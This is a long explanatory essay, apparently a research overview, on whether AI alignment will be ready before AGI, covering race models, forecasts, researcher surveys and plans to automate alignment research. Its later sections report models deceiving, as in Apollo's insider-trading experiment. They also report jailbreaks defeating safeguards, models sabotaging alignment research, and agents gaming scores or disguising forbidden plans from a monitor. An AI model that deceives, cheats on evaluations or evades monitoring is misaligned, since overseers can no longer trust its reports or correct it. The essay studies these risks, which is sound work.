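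We can put part of this objection into numbers. Suppose that if alignment is ready first, there is a 90% chance that builders use it properly and things go well, and that if it isn't, there is still a 30% chance that things go well. With the original 17% chance that alignment is ready first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 40%. More than half of that comes from cases in which alignment wasn't ready first. Anyone who finds the 30% realistic should therefore care at least as much about making an imperfectly understood AGI safer as about reaching a complete solution. Yudkowsky would probably put that figure near zero, in which case he can still treat the race as decisive.

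The difficulty can also be expressed as a ratio: the years humanity would take to build an aligned AGI if it built none until it was more than 95% confident of its safety, divided by the years it will take to build AGI in the world as it is. This ratio is sometimes called the alignment tax. The person who proposed it roughly estimated what different groups believed it to be: about 1 for machine-learning researchers who dismiss the problem, 1.1 to 1.5 for leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and a substantial chance of 2 or more for many researchers at MIRI.

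We can convert these ratios to odds in the simple race if we treat 95% confidence as being ready. Humanity then has to wait for the later of the two dates, which averages a + g − ag/(a + g). A ratio of 1.1 means a 73% chance that alignment comes first, 1.5 means an even chance, and 2 means 38%. Averages of 50 and 10 years give a ratio of about 5, so the example that gives 17% is pessimistic.

No one knows much about how hard alignment is, and that uncertainty also affects the odds. If a is equally likely to be 5 years or 95, it still averages 50, but alignment's chance of coming first is the average of 67% and 10%, or 38%. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that the problem is easy. Finding out how hard alignment is might be easier than solving it, and would help people decide how much to rely on research and how much on delay.

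### Models in which safety is a matter of degree

Several published models don't assume a single date on which alignment is ready. *Against racing to AGI* describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which safety research extends a "safety range", the most capable AI that a developer can safely build or use. Other research moves the "capability frontier", the most capable AI the developer has built so far. The developer is safe as long as the safety range stays ahead of the frontier, so it can be ready for this year's system but not for next year's.

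Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and lets the danger fall gradually. More capable AI raises the monthly chance of catastrophe, and accumulated safety knowledge lowers it. In the illustrative scenario, a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the danger of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. Some danger comes from taking the next step in capability, and some from each month that existing systems keep running. A delay lets safety knowledge build up before the next step, but it also adds months of running existing systems. If safety research achieved nothing during those months, slowing down could make a catastrophe more likely.

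The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows how much this matters. In its scenario, the final system is 57 times as dangerous as the proposed safety limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If all available computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17, which fits within the 30 months allowed for development. If safety research were half as productive, the job would take 34 months, and no division of the computing power could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. The inputs come from Gan's own assumptions and from judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the example illustrates how the problem works but doesn't estimate how many months are actually available.

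The race formula leaves out people's decisions about when AGI arrives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (speed 0) to full speed (speed 1). A safety threshold advances by itself at a speed s between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits proportional to e^(αx − βy), where α is larger than β, so its own progress raises its profits by more than its rival's progress lowers them.

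Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Firms that race always go at full speed. Under pacing, two equally capable firms at the threshold move forward only as fast as it does, and a firm that falls behind may catch up. Let h be the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual risks. Their main theorem says which behaviour can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it:

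1. If h is less than (1 − s)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
2. If h lies between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, either can be an equilibrium.
3. If h is greater than (1 − s)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the growth in profits that two firms give up by pacing together. If they would lose less than that from the risk, each would rather race. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. That firm would give up all the extra growth from its own progress by slowing down, so it takes a greater danger to make it slow down. With α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At h = 0.9, both firms would do better if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

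Faster safety research lowers both limits. The threshold then moves at closer to the firms' full speed, so the firms give up less by staying behind it. Progress on a can therefore make builders more willing to lengthen g, a benefit of alignment research that the simple race leaves out. But the theorem takes the speed of safety research as given, and it assumes that both firms can see where the threshold is, which real developers can't. Fast safety research also can't rule out a race on its own. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

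## Estimates of whether alignment will be ready in time

To estimate the chance that alignment will be ready before AGI, a forecaster needs to know roughly how long each will take. Thousands of people have forecast the date of AGI, but very few have estimated how long alignment will take, and most of those estimates were guesses.

### How long alignment might take

In 2013, Muehlhauser guessed that solving alignment would take 50 to 150 years, one of the few estimates to name a number of years. He offered it among some quickly sketched thoughts, without a calculation. The conditions he attached look doubtful today, because researchers are racing the builders of unsafe AI and disagree about which problems are the right ones. If we ignore those conditions and use the simple race formula with AGI 10 years away on average, the chance that alignment is ready first is 17% at 50 years, the same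 as in the formula's main example, and 6% at 150 years. One of his readers thought it would be more useful to know how often a team that believed it had solved the problem would be right. A forecast of a date leaves this out, since researchers might declare themselves ready years before they were.

OpenAI set a much shorter target in July 2023. In episode 24 of the AXRP podcast (2023), Jan Leike said that he and Ilya Sutskever would lead a team that aimed to align superintelligent AI within four years, by July 2027, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In another interview that year, Leike said that he did not know how to align a system vastly more intelligent than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. He thought it was enough to align the next generation of models.

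Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. Its five marks are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Olah sketched how different groups spread their beliefs along this scale. Anthropic's curve has its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo, and a second one around impossible. The scale shows why people disagree so much about the danger, but it has no units, so a position on it can't be converted into a number of years.

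In 2026 an alignment researcher tried to supply the units. He had language models make rough estimates of how many person-years of work each of the three middle marks represents, and of how many people have already put into alignment:

| Project | Work counted | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Safety work only | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Apollo | All the rocketry that led to the moon landings | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
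| P versus NP | All the work needed, most of it still to come | since 1971 | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Alignment so far | Alignment and safety research | since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

By this count, P versus NP needs about as much work as steam engine safety did. It is further along Olah's scale because few people can work on it and more money would not produce the missing idea. The marks beyond Apollo therefore measure how much a problem depends on new concepts. Soares made the same point when he said that some research has to happen in sequence, however many people are available.

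The researcher then looked up how far the historical projects had got when they had received as much work as alignment has now. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and much of thermodynamics but at least three-quarters of the work remained. It reached 27,000 around 1900, when the work was almost finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years in 1945, with the German V-2, and 27,000 in 1954, when most informed people would have said that a moon landing was decades or generations away. He thought alignment was less complete than steam engine safety had been at the same stage but further along than rocketry had been. He therefore concluded that alignment will probably take more work than steam engine safety and less than rocketry, unless it needs a change of basic concepts, which he doubted but could not rule out.

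His gut feeling was that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI systems could take over. The field grows by about 20% a year, so in five years its cumulative work will be about two and a half times what it is now, which would bring alignment to 25% or 50%. If the field grew by 50% a year instead, the total would quadruple, bringing alignment to 40% or 80%. Even the highest figure falls short of his goal, which was to finish alignment in five years because he thought AGI might arrive any time from then on.

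We can extend his arithmetic to estimate when alignment would be complete. At 20% growth, it would be complete in about 2039 if it is 10% done now, and in about 2035 if it is 20% done. At 50% growth, the dates are about 2034 and 2032.

These dates look more precise than they are. The researcher used the historical comparison to check his gut feeling, not to derive the figure of 10%. Someone who thinks alignment is only 1% done could accept every number in the table and still get a date after 2050. The numbers in the table are shaky as well. One model's estimate of past alignment work was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another's was 12,000 to 26,000. The researcher found no clear reason for the difference and wondered whether one of the models was giving bad answers on purpose. The largest item in the steam engine total is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, based on 500 to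 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years. That comes to at least 22,500, so either there were far fewer inspectors for most of the period or the sum is wrong. Adding up person-years also assumes that a large field finishes sooner than a small one, which Soares denied.

Alignment could fail even if the problem is near the easy end of the scale. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, thinks that if researchers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail. Another writer answered that they could well fail unless governments and AI companies start to take the risk of extinction more seriously. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, but steam engines were not reasonably safe until about 1900, and engineers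 learned a great deal in between from boilers that exploded.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive span more than twenty years, partly because forecasters define it differently. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, had a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the first fully general system, from about 1,900 people. The fully general system has to pass harder tests, including physically assembling a model car from instructions.

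In February 2026, the organisers of a conference on existential risk conducted a survey before the event of people who lead or shape work on existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts as well as superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) counts a system as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply very roughly a 40% chance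 (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

People who expect AGI soon often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow from a day's work to two or three months' work in two years. Most of the tasks measured are in software, though, so a system could do months of programming and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test in dozens of other occupations.

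Whether alignment will be ready before AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If alignment is finished between 2032 and 2039, as in the calculation above, it will come after Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI but before the expert panel's median date for AGI. It would be ready by the conference's date of 2033 only under the most favourable of the four assumptions. The panel's demanding definition may not be the right one to use here, because a system that did AI research better than people but was poor at tax law would not meet it, and people would still need to have aligned that system.

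### What researchers expect

The most direct evidence on whether alignment will be solved before AGI is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Asked to rate the statement "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to ..." on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, they most often chose "somewhat disagree". AE Studio, which ran the survey, now claims on its website that under 10% of people in the field expect present methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives, presumably referring to these answers. The result suits AE Studio, because it works on approaches that it thinks other researchers neglect, but it has published the anonymised data for anyone to check.

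Almost all respondents came from a post on LessWrong, where worry about AI is common, and most were under 30. A commenter who had abandoned the questionnaire suspected that the respondents were largely junior people with time to spare. Berg and his co-authors replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Some 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The sample seems good enough to show that pessimism was widespread, but not to show what share of the field was pessimistic.

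The answers also don't show how pessimistic people were, because somebody who gave alignment a 40% chance and somebody who gave it 5% could both "somewhat disagree" with the statement. In answer to another question, most respondents said they did not expect AGI within five years, so many must have thought that even five years or more would not be enough. Respondents wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did expect AGI within five years. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

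More recent surveys tend to ask about catastrophe. The 59 people at the 2026 conference gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. People in the field call such an estimate P(doom). These estimates reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more.

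A person's P(doom) reveals little about how likely they think alignment is to be ready. Suppose two people both put P(doom) at 25%, and both think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if alignment is ready before AGI. If the first thinks the chance of catastrophe is 70% when alignment isn't ready, they must believe alignment has a 75% chance of being ready. If the second thinks that chance is only 30%, they must believe alignment has just a 25% chance of being ready. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive and uses them to make rough estimates of P(doom). This is better than stating a single number, because readers can see how much of the estimated chance of survival depends on alignment and how much on something else.

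Breaking an estimate into parts does not make it reliable, however. One essayist divided the argument that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone into five stages and multiplied their probabilities to get 2.6%. That result requires an average of about 48% per stage. If each stage were 60%, the result would be 8%, and at 70% it would be 17%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a claim was closer to 48% or 60%. A critic accused the essayist of making the danger look improbable by listing many steps, the mistake Yudkowsky had warned about.

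### Whether alignment is nearly solved

Since late 2025 some researchers have argued that alignment is much further along than 10% or 20%. As early as August 2020, John Wentworth estimated in *Alignment By Default* that there was roughly a 10% chance AI would turn out aligned if people just kept improving deep learning with more data, more computing power and whatever seemed to work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, now thinks this is basically what is happening. He told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he left his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research.

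According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, changed his mind even more. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. One of his reasons was that current models are better aligned than he had expected. He is also optimistic that weaker, aligned models can help people supervise stronger ones.

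Part of the case for optimism is that language models learn first from an enormous quantity of human writing, and so pick up a good understanding of what people value. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values at all. The most impressive systems at the time learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself, and it was hard to see how this would teach kindness. Language models' grasp of human values removes one old worry, that a superintelligence would do harm because it had misunderstood its instructions, but a system might still understand what people want and pursue something else.

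Garriga-Alonso sets out the rest of his case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, where he says he is fairly but not fully convinced. He had expected that the more developers trained models by rewarding results, the more the models would pursue the rewards at people's expense. Instead, he sees models getting better at doing what developers intend, and he compares them to the world's most intelligent 12-year-old.

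In one experiment Garriga-Alonso discusses, the research group Apollo had a model act as a trader at a struggling company. One colleague told the model about a coming merger and warned that trading on the tip would be illegal. Another said everyone was counting on the model, and it bought the shares. Apollo called this strategic deception, but Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had correctly taken the hint that its managers wanted the trade. He points out that the misbehaviour fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged insider trading, and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. In another experiment, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a model to avoid setting off a lie detector that reads its internal activity. Lying fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso had expected the model to learn to fool the detector, and was surprised that such a simple method worked.

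The trading experiment supports him only up to a point. The model followed a clear rule when it had one, but nobody can write one for every situation in which a powerful system might do harm. He admits that a result on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, is less encouraging. Researchers at FAR.AI found that without training specifically to resist attacks, larger models were not consistently better at resisting them. Larger models did learn more from such training, but for every model in the study, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. He calls this basically a wash.

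Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, is much more worried than Garriga-Alonso about the same models. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, said that they deceive people, cheat on their tasks, and flatter users so badly that companies have had to withdraw some versions. Attackers had found prompts that defeated every safeguard on leading models within a week of testing. In controlled experiments, models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to sabotage alignment research. The two men disagree less about what has happened than about how much it matters. Garriga-Alonso sees faults that shrink with each release, while Gleave sees faults in models from developers in several countries and thinks people are only as safe as the least safe model.

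Many critics of the optimists accept that today's models behave well. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most of them are "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and those of an average person. But he argues that people can still check what these models do, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how systems that people can't check would behave. Leike agrees, and told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

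Going from 45% to 6.5%, the middles of Dalrymple's two ranges, divides the odds of extinction by about twelve. If he changed his estimate only because models had behaved well, that behaviour would have to be about twelve times as likely in a world that was going to survive as in one that wasn't. Hubinger and Leike would say that it is nearly as likely in both, because even in the doomed world the models of 2026 would be weak enough for people to catch and correct their faults, and the trouble would start later. On that view, the good behaviour should hardly change anyone's estimate. Dalrymple had other reasons, which may explain much of the change in his estimate, but anyone reassured mainly by the models' good behaviour needs to explain why a dangerous future would look different at this stage.

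Garriga-Alonso argues that models too weak to take over are also too weak to hide a plan to do so. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and when he wrote his essay he knew of no case of that reasoning showing a real plan to seize power. If training tended to produce such ambitions, he would expect to see clumsy early versions. This is a good argument against current models being secretly hostile, but Hubinger doesn't think they are. He expects the danger to come from later training, in which a model pursues goals over weeks or months and earns more reward if it gathers resources and avoids interruption. Without that training, a model has had no reason to develop an ambition to seize power. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* criticizes casual optimists on the same grounds. Its author does trust current models, but mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried.

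The two sides also disagree about how suddenly AI capabilities will change. Garriga-Alonso expects each model to be only slightly more capable than the last, so that people can fail many times, learn from each failure and use each aligned model to help supervise the next. Hubinger replied that progress may be smooth but is exponential, so the gap between one model and its successor keeps growing, and supervision gets harder each time. Another participant pointed out that whether the gap grows depends on how capability is measured. The length of task that models can complete grows exponentially, but the logarithm of that length grows linearly, as do the leading models' scores on some combined measures of ability. Nobody knows which of these measures tracks the difficulty of supervising a model. Hubinger conceded that the question was tricky but still found the exponential measure more persuasive.

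Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) gives more direct evidence about supervision. He writes that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, where people most need help judging a model's work. The team made little progress and does not really know why. Leike remains optimistic about alignment as a whole, but this result is stronger evidence than many examples of models behaving politely, because the team was testing something researchers would need for superhuman systems.

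Even if models keep getting better aligned, they may not improve fast enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have so far also been more aligned, by several measures, but that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. A model that makes a serious mistake once in ten thousand tasks is tolerable as a writing assistant but might not be if it manages a power grid. The graphs illustrate the author's intuitions rather than data. In December 2025, Stuart Russell said that companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. He believes this is possible but doesn't expect it to happen without regulation.

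Similar estimates of the risk from misalignment can assume very different amounts of further safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate internationally and people invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple's range of 5–8% includes the same number, but he assumes no further progress on alignment, so they disagree greatly about how dangerous AI would be if alignment research stopped today. Garriga-Alonso is closer to Greenblatt on this. He told Hubinger that alignment was on track, but added that this was largely because Anthropic's researchers were doing such good work, and that if everyone in the field quit now, "we'd be in terrible shape".

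## Having AI systems do the alignment research

The leading AI companies plan to have AI systems that are not yet superhuman do more and more of the alignment research, fast enough to keep pace with the systems that are making models more capable. Leike's team at OpenAI set out to do this in 2023, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still gives help with alignment as one reason for building an automated AI researcher.

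Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares two ways to align a superintelligence. People could work out how to do it unaided, or they could first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term Carlsmith takes from Leike. An alignment MVP is an AI system that safely does every kind of thinking alignment research requires, at least as well as the best human researchers. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same job. So if people could succeed unaided, they could also succeed by building an MVP first, and Carlsmith thinks they would probably do so sooner. They might also succeed with an MVP's help even if they couldn't unaided.

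The plan depends on timing as well as difficulty. A system that matches the best alignment researchers can probably also do a great deal of capability research. A laboratory might therefore have very little time between getting such a system and getting one it can't supervise.

### From one model to the next

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how such a programme might run. They call the successive models Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on.

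1. People establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 do research on how to align Agent 1. At first they write code, run experiments and look for misbehaviour, while people choose the questions.
3. People check the results and combine them into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
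4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then does the research on Agent 2.

People delegate more with each round. Eventually the agents propose the research directions and assemble much of the safety assessment themselves, and the human researchers' role is roughly that of a funder reading reports from its projects. The plan depends on the steps between models being as small as Garriga-Alonso expects, so that each model can help align the next.

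If the agents and their supervisors can't find a way to align the next model, they know it and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. The developer then deploys a misaligned model and has it work on its own successor. For illustration, suppose each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right. Ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but here the wrongly trusted model would be doing the later work.

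This can happen even if the agents aren't scheming, because an honest agent can make a mistake that nobody notices. The safety assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the next agent's research.

### Ten faults that tests can measure

The best evidence for the plan comes from problems where results are easy to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that already have public tests, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception and giving in to jailbreaks.

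For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the existing research, and then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to correct the fault in a small open model. For each attempt, an agent wrote up a proposed training method before testing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The five agents could see and build on one another's results.

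A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They forbade copying answers from a stronger model and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

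On all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the fault in almost every comparison when an automated auditor tried to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation. These improvements were only partial. In two trials on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

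For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and partly reflects luck. A comparison with people who could also iterate would be more informative.

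Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not including the computing power for training.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not, and the two sets did about equally well. Once people had chosen the faults and the tests, their suggestions about how to proceed made no measurable difference.

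A monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No flagged method was among the reported results. The 2.4% is a lower limit because it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the final judge of each suspicious case, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

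In another experiment, closer to the loop that laboratories have in mind, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score to 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

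This is an impressive result for so little data, but the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is where Hubinger expects dangerous goals to arise.

### Two questions without a score

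Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model fees, processors for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

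They rejected both. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the paper on tables got 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. Of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected them to get stuck on errors. Kirgis et al. found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

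The agents lacked judgement. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches, but it settled on one after five. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but gave them up after small, weak experiments. The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees.

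Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One agent's reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better design. We can't tell from this how good the AI reviewers are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

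Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which might do better.

Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why it did so well in one and so badly in the other. Chen's agents learned within about an hour whether an idea had worked, and could try another 150. The agents in the second experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, and on this evidence AI systems are ready to take over much more of the first than the second.

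### What the laboratories measure

AI companies report a similar division. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

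By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures of activity.

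Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given the code and data from a published paper and must reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but in this test the paper's author has already chosen the question and the experiment to answer it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now find that the slow part of programming is reviewing what Claude has written. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If human review took a fifth of the original time and got no faster, the job could go at most five times as fast, even if everything else took no time. Review is also the part of alignment research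 that people should be least willing to rush.

No one has a good measure of how much faster research as a whole is going. Companies sometimes ask their staff, but METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI systems do all of it. If that happens, there will be less time for alignment while the agents still need human judgement.

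### Whether automation helps alignment more than capability

AI systems could do excellent alignment research without making alignment more likely to be ready before AGI, because the same systems also do capability research. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, thought it plausible that AI systems would be doing most AI research before any of them was powerful enough to threaten humanity. He expected automation to speed up both kinds of research about equally from then on, so alignment would stay behind if it was already behind.

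*Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* suggests that many tasks in alignment research are typical of software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging complicated code and finding good training data. An agent that does these tasks well in AI development will also do them well in alignment research.

Gao listed three ways his argument could fail, and doubted all of them. The first is that automation might help capability research less than alignment research, because capability research depends mainly on adding hardware while alignment depends on ideas. He answered that companies may rely on hardware only because careful custom engineering is expensive, and automation would make it cheap. He added that until automation is complete, AI will multiply the output of human researchers, and far more of them work on capability than on alignment.

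OpenAI's experience gives this exception slightly more support than Gao did. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its research, and may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Carlsmith has the impression that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. If both are right, an unlimited supply of competent agents would help alignment research more than capabilities research, at least until alignment researchers also needed to train very large models.

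The second possibility is that companies give alignment a larger share of their automated researchers. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that they should direct the labour of the most advanced systems towards safety. Moving models to alignment would be much easier than moving people. Yudkowsky thought a good alignment researcher needed ten years of training, but a company can assign a copy of a model to a different project in an afternoon.

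Moving research effort to alignment might also slow capability research only a little, because alignment starts from a small share. Suppose a company raises alignment's share of its research effort from 2%, roughly the proportion of OpenAI's staff in 2023 who worked on aligning superhuman systems, to 10%. Alignment then has five times as much labour, while capability research loses only about 8% of its own. In the simple race, where alignment takes 50 years on average and capability research takes 10, this raises alignment's chance of coming first from 17% to 52% if progress is proportional to labour.

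That calculation assumes all the work can run in parallel. If half of it has to happen in sequence and gains nothing from more labour, the chance rises only from 8% to 21%. Agents that think faster than people could shorten the sequential half too, but they would also help capability researchers.

Gao doubted companies would make the shift. If they were willing to, he would have expected them to have put more into alignment already. He also thought several companies would automate their research at about the same time, so those that favoured alignment would have to control most of the world's automated research, and they would lose ground to any company that didn't favour it.

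In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. It reported that the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, and that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI says this happened because computing power remains valuable and naturally goes to other uses. These figures cover one week and don't show how much of the other work concerned safety, but they suggest that slowing a company's most dangerous project won't move resources to alignment unless somebody decides to move them.

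Gao's third exception is that alignment, or an agreement to slow down, might turn out to be easy. He thought people were very likely to underestimate how hard alignment is, and he was discouraged by the record of computer security, one of the few comparable problems. He was not very confident in the model as a whole and thought the exceptions deserved more study.

The second exception seems the most promising, since it depends on a decision companies could make. The first is awkward because automation should favour alignment most where alignment depends more on ideas than on hardware, which is also where people find it hardest to judge an AI system's work.

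### Checking work that no experiment settles

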